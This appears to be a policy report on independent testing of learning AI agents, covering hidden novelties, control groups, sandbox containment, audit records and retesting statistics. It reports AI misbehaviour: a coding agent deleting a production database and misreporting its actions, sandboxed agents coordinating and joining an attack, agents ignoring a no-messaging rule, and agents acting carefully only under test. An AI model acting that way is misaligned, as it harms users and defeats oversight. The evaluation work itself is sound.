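Academic evaluators are independent of developers but still need their cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access to their models, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. The law rarely helps these researchers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap.

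The claim that such benchmarks are scarce is therefore wrong for most of the properties taken individually but right for the combination. SAIL-ON had hidden novelties and separate evaluators, but most of its interactive domains were games and it did not measure forgetting. PATH-Bench measures forgetting, but its rules never change and its data are public.

### Why few tests combine these properties

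Expert time is one obstacle to building these benchmarks. Asawa and colleagues could not build Continual Learning Bench from existing benchmarks because those tasks are designed to be independent of each other. They designed six tasks from scratch, and two or three specialists reviewed each one. Each specialist spent an average of 2.1 hours per task in each round, or about 25 to 38 hours a round for all six tasks. Longer sequences would be more realistic but harder to validate. Computing is a smaller obstacle at this scale, since a full run costs about $8 to $63.

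Incentives also work against hidden tests. Researchers gain recognition when others use their benchmark, which gives them a reason to publish the data. A developer has little to gain from a test it cannot prepare for and whose results it cannot control.

A novelty also loses much of its value as a test once it is published. If developers know about a change, such as the scheduled migration in Continual Learning Bench, the test partly measures how they prepared for it.

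Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as likely as public ones to become saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart. This is weak evidence against keeping tasks private, because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private and scores can converge without any leak. The finding better supports replacing private tasks regularly, which Akhtar and colleagues recommend, than publishing them.

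### A renewable supply of novelties

Some benchmarks already replace their contents. LiveBench adds problems from recent competitions every month, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). This makes memorised answers less useful, but a new mathematics problem does not necessarily violate any of the agent's assumptions.

Singh and colleagues' generator does break assumptions, and it produced 4,000 altered tasks for training alone. However, it keeps a task only if GPT-5.5 solves it at least once, which excludes the tasks that may interest a regulator most. Testers could keep the unsolved tasks, because the generator also writes a working solution for each. But they would then need another way to judge whether an agent could reasonably discover that solution without being told about the change.

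Incident records can supply hazards that no test designer invented. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that turns reports of agent failures into offline tests. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared one database. ROGUE-AI builds one version of the situation in which running the software's tests wipes the production records, and another in which the tests use a temporary database.

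AI agents built 108 such replications of 96 incidents, at $3.28 each. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Of the 72 incidents that had caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker.

A publicly reported incident is no longer new to developers, so replicating it tests whether they have dealt with a known hazard. The result helps an investigator decide what the developers should have foreseen. To test how systems handle unforeseen changes, evaluators would have to alter the incident's details or use incidents reported in confidence.

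Replications also depend on the quality of the reports and on the builder's judgement. Wang, Alam and colleagues had to correct 76 of 253 incident records. When a second AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only six of its versions gave the same result as the first on whether the harm recurred. Chance may explain some of the disagreement, since each version had only about three runs with the hazard.

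### An independent body to hold them

A body independent of developers could keep novelties secret until their first use. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that private benchmarks give the curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. It also notes that AI evaluations lack the proctors, identity checks and appeals of high-stakes exams for people. The independent body could provide all three by supervising each run, confirming that the agent is the version on sale, and letting developers challenge novelties they consider faulty. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each novelty before the test and the novelty itself after retiring it, so that outsiders could check that nobody had altered it.

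Medical laboratories offer a useful precedent. Under US federal rules, approved outside programmes regularly send laboratories samples without revealing the expected results, and staff must test them in the same way as patients' samples. Each round uses new samples, so the answers to old ones need not stay secret. But laboratories know which substances they may have to measure, so the scheme tests routine competence more than adaptation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites another precedent, the FDA's rule on accredited third-party certification for food.

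Existing financial supervision could also include such tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* finds that requirements for independent evaluation are concentrated in financial supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, requires qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of financial firms' AI providers every year. The European Commission has committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, but this does not oblige any provider to submit to testing.

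Novelties are harder to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer may be able to read them in its logs after the first run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends secure infrastructure that gives evaluators deep access while protecting developers' intellectual property. Similar arrangements could protect the evaluators' novelties, but the document notes that practice lags behind what is technically possible. Until practice catches up, a cautious body would assume that a developer knows a novelty after one use.

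### Controls

An agent may fail after a change for reasons unrelated to the change, or recover without learning anything. Each control tests a different explanation.

| Control | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The same cases without the change | Whether the agent would have failed anyway |
| A frozen copy that keeps its earlier notes but cannot update them | Whether learning after the change helped |
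| A copy with memory off | Whether stored experience helps or harms |
| A baseline agent | Whether the change troubles an ordinary competent system |
| People | How well someone could reasonably be expected to adapt |

AdaExploreBench shows why the no-change control is necessary. The eight models tested averaged about 37% on a scale where random choice scores zero and perfect choice scores 100%. Without the rule change, they averaged about 43%, so most of their shortfall came from difficulty learning even a stable rule.

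Each control adds another set of runs, and runs with people usually cost the most. Testers could run the automated controls on every novelty and test people on only a random sample of the novelties.

### Containment

A test of unexpected behaviour can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with agents in sandboxes, environments meant to be isolated. Wang, Alam and colleagues recount that some agents found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

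ROGUE-AI reproduced the first step, in which agents began to coordinate. Half of the agents in each run lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. A rule against messaging was ineffective, as 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Wang, Alam and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to keep shared services out of the sandbox.

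Stricter isolation makes a test less realistic. ROGUE-AI could not reproduce the later escape, because that escape depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure. An agent may also recognise that an artificial environment is a test, and Kapoor and colleagues think trying to hide this from leading models is increasingly futile. They argue that such recognition matters little when measuring what an agent can do. It matters more for accountability, because an agent that is careful only during tests could pass and still cause harm at work. Testers could make tests harder to recognise by mixing altered cases into a copy of the agent's normal workload, but the agent might still recognise them.

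### Records an outsider can check

Many benchmark results are hard for outsiders to verify. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that each result come with an evidence package of scores, settings and random seeds. Independent evaluators would rerun 2% of submissions, and a governing body would settle disputes.

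Hidden novelties complicate this, because a complete package would reveal them. The testing body could give regulators and courts confidential access at first, then publish the logs when it retires the novelty. Logs that contain customers' data would need further protection.

The record should also include the state of the environment after the run, since an agent's own account may be false. Replit's agent, for example, misreported what it did. ROGUE-AI's software checks files, ledgers, sent mail and network logs to determine whether harm occurred.

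### Funding and retesting

SAIL-ON's evaluators worked under a programme that ended in 2023. Continual Learning Bench has support from the Laude Institute and Snorkel AI, some of whose staff helped write it, and its creators hope volunteers will contribute new tasks. Such support can launch a benchmark but does not guarantee years of new hidden novelties, appeals and retests. If developers chose and paid their own testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient. A levy on all developers would weaken that incentive, but a government would have to impose it.

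The rules also need to specify when a system that learns must be tested again. Reasonable triggers would be a change of model or harness, a serious incident, or the system having learned from a set number of new cases. Testers should use a copy of the system and delete it afterwards, so that the version in use does not learn from the test. They should also repeat older tasks and set a minimum score for each ability the system is supposed to retain.

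More frequent retesting uses up novelties faster. Thirty new ones a month would be 360 a year, but annual tests could leave a changed system unchecked for almost 12 months. A compromise would be to use retired novelties to check for old mistakes each month and save new ones for less frequent tests. The monthly checks could be cheap, since rerunning ROGUE-AI on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

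Retesting rules should also cover missing results. When Wang, Alam and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 5.5, a safety filter returned empty replies in 30 replications and a setup error excluded 15 more. In the remaining 63 replications, the model caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard. Its rate across all 108 is unknown, and counting the empty replies as safe could make the model look safer than it would be in use.

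### What 30 novelties can show

Suppose a testing body draws 30 novelties independently and the agent has no serious failure on any of them. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The agent could therefore still fail on nearly one novelty in ten. (ROGUE-AI uses a slightly different formula, which gives 11% for 30 runs.) Ruling out lower failure rates requires testing many more novelties.

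| Novelties without a serious failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These bounds assume that the novelties are independent. If the 30 were minor variations on six changes and the agent always did equally well on variations of the same change, the test would provide only six independent results, and the upper bound would be 39%. Running one novelty 30 times measures how reliably the agent handles that novelty, but gives almost no information about how it handles others.

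Even with 3,000 independent draws, the bound applies only to novelties the generator could produce, in the proportions it produces them. Tests from a generator that only changes policy wording cannot show how an agent responds to a failed payment system. A failure requires fewer assumptions to interpret, because one well-documented run is enough to show that the agent can make that mistake.

### An illustration: an agent that handles insurance claims

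The following design and all its results are hypothetical. A vendor sells an agent that decides home-insurance claims and learns by writing notes. A testing body gives it 400 realistic claims in sequence. The policy initially excludes damage from slow leaks. After claim 180, a point chosen at random, the policy file contains new wording that covers slow leaks from a certain date onward. Nobody announces the change, but the agent can open the file at any time.

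Of the remaining 220 claims, 40 concern slow leaks covered by the new wording. Another 20 concern earlier slow leaks, which the old wording still excludes. These 20 test whether the agent can learn the new rule without losing the old one. The body runs the controls on the same claims and counts correct decisions.

| System | New wording (40) | Old wording (20) | Other claims (160) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
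| Agent that keeps learning | 30 | 14 | 152 | 89% |
| Agent with notes frozen at the change | 8 | 19 | 152 | 81% |
| Agent with memory off | 26 | 17 | 144 | 85% |
| Baseline: existing claims software | 0 | 20 | 140 | 73% |
| Experienced claims staff | 36 | 19 | 154 | 95% |

The frozen agent does much worse under the new wording than the agent with no memory, which suggests its outdated notes are causing wrongful refusals. The learning agent recovers from this but applies the new rule to some old claims, so it does worse on those than the frozen agent. Neither problem is visible in the 89% total. In a separate run without the change, the learning agent decides 57 of the 60 slow-leak claims correctly, so slow leaks are not difficult in themselves. Its log from the run with the change shows that it refused seven valid claims before it first cited the new wording.

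A regulator could conclude that this version of the agent may refuse valid claims for a while after a policy change, and could require the insurer to have a person check refusals during that period. But the regulator could not estimate how often the agent would mishandle changes in general, because the sequence contains only one novelty. If the agent passed 30 sequences with independently drawn changes, the regulator could put an upper bound of about 10% on the chance of a serious failure per change of those kinds. For an insurer that makes four such changes a year, the chance of at least one serious failure could still be as high as 33%.

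A buyer would learn that the agent's memory is useful overall but needs supervision after a change. Telling the agent whenever the policy changes might be a simple remedy, since disclosure helped Singh and colleagues' agents. To choose between two vendors, the buyer would need both agents' results on the same sequences.

A policyholder whose claim was wrongly refused could not use the score to prove why. She would need the agent's log and a copy of its notes from the day of the refusal. If the notes contained the same outdated instruction that caused failures in the test, the test record would be strong evidence that the vendor could have foreseen the problem. But a perfect test result would not show that the agent had handled her claim correctly.

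### Spending on monitoring instead

An insurer might do better to spend the money on monitoring the agent after deployment. Monitoring checks the current version of the agent on real claims, and nobody has to guess what will change. Suppose the agent refuses 3,000 claims a month and a new policy wording makes 1% of those refusals wrong. If staff review 300 refusals at random and recognise every error, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful refusal in the first month. About 30 people will have received wrongful refusals, but the insurer can reopen their claims.

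Discovering a failure only after it happens is less acceptable when the harm is hard to undo, as with a deleted database, or when many copies of an agent fail at once. Monitoring also provides no evidence about changes that have not yet happened. For example, a year of good decisions under one policy wording does not show how the agent will respond to a different wording.

Monitoring depends on someone recognising and reporting failures, so public records are a poor guide to how common failures are. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the limitations of these records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) relays a similar warning from NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents, that its reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. A random review like the insurer's can be used to estimate a rate, but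 outsiders may never see the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that when incident data stay inside a company, outsiders cannot analyse them or hold the developer accountable.

For frequent, reversible decisions that staff can check, monitoring should probably get most of the budget. Testing before release should get more of it where a single failure could do lasting damage. Monitoring can also supply new cases for testing, and testers can use a matched control to check whether the suspected cause produces the harm. The number of incidents in ROGUE-AI's catalogue that qualify for replication grew from 63 first reported in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Its builders could use only public incidents, so companies that keep their records private limit what independent testers can learn from past failures.
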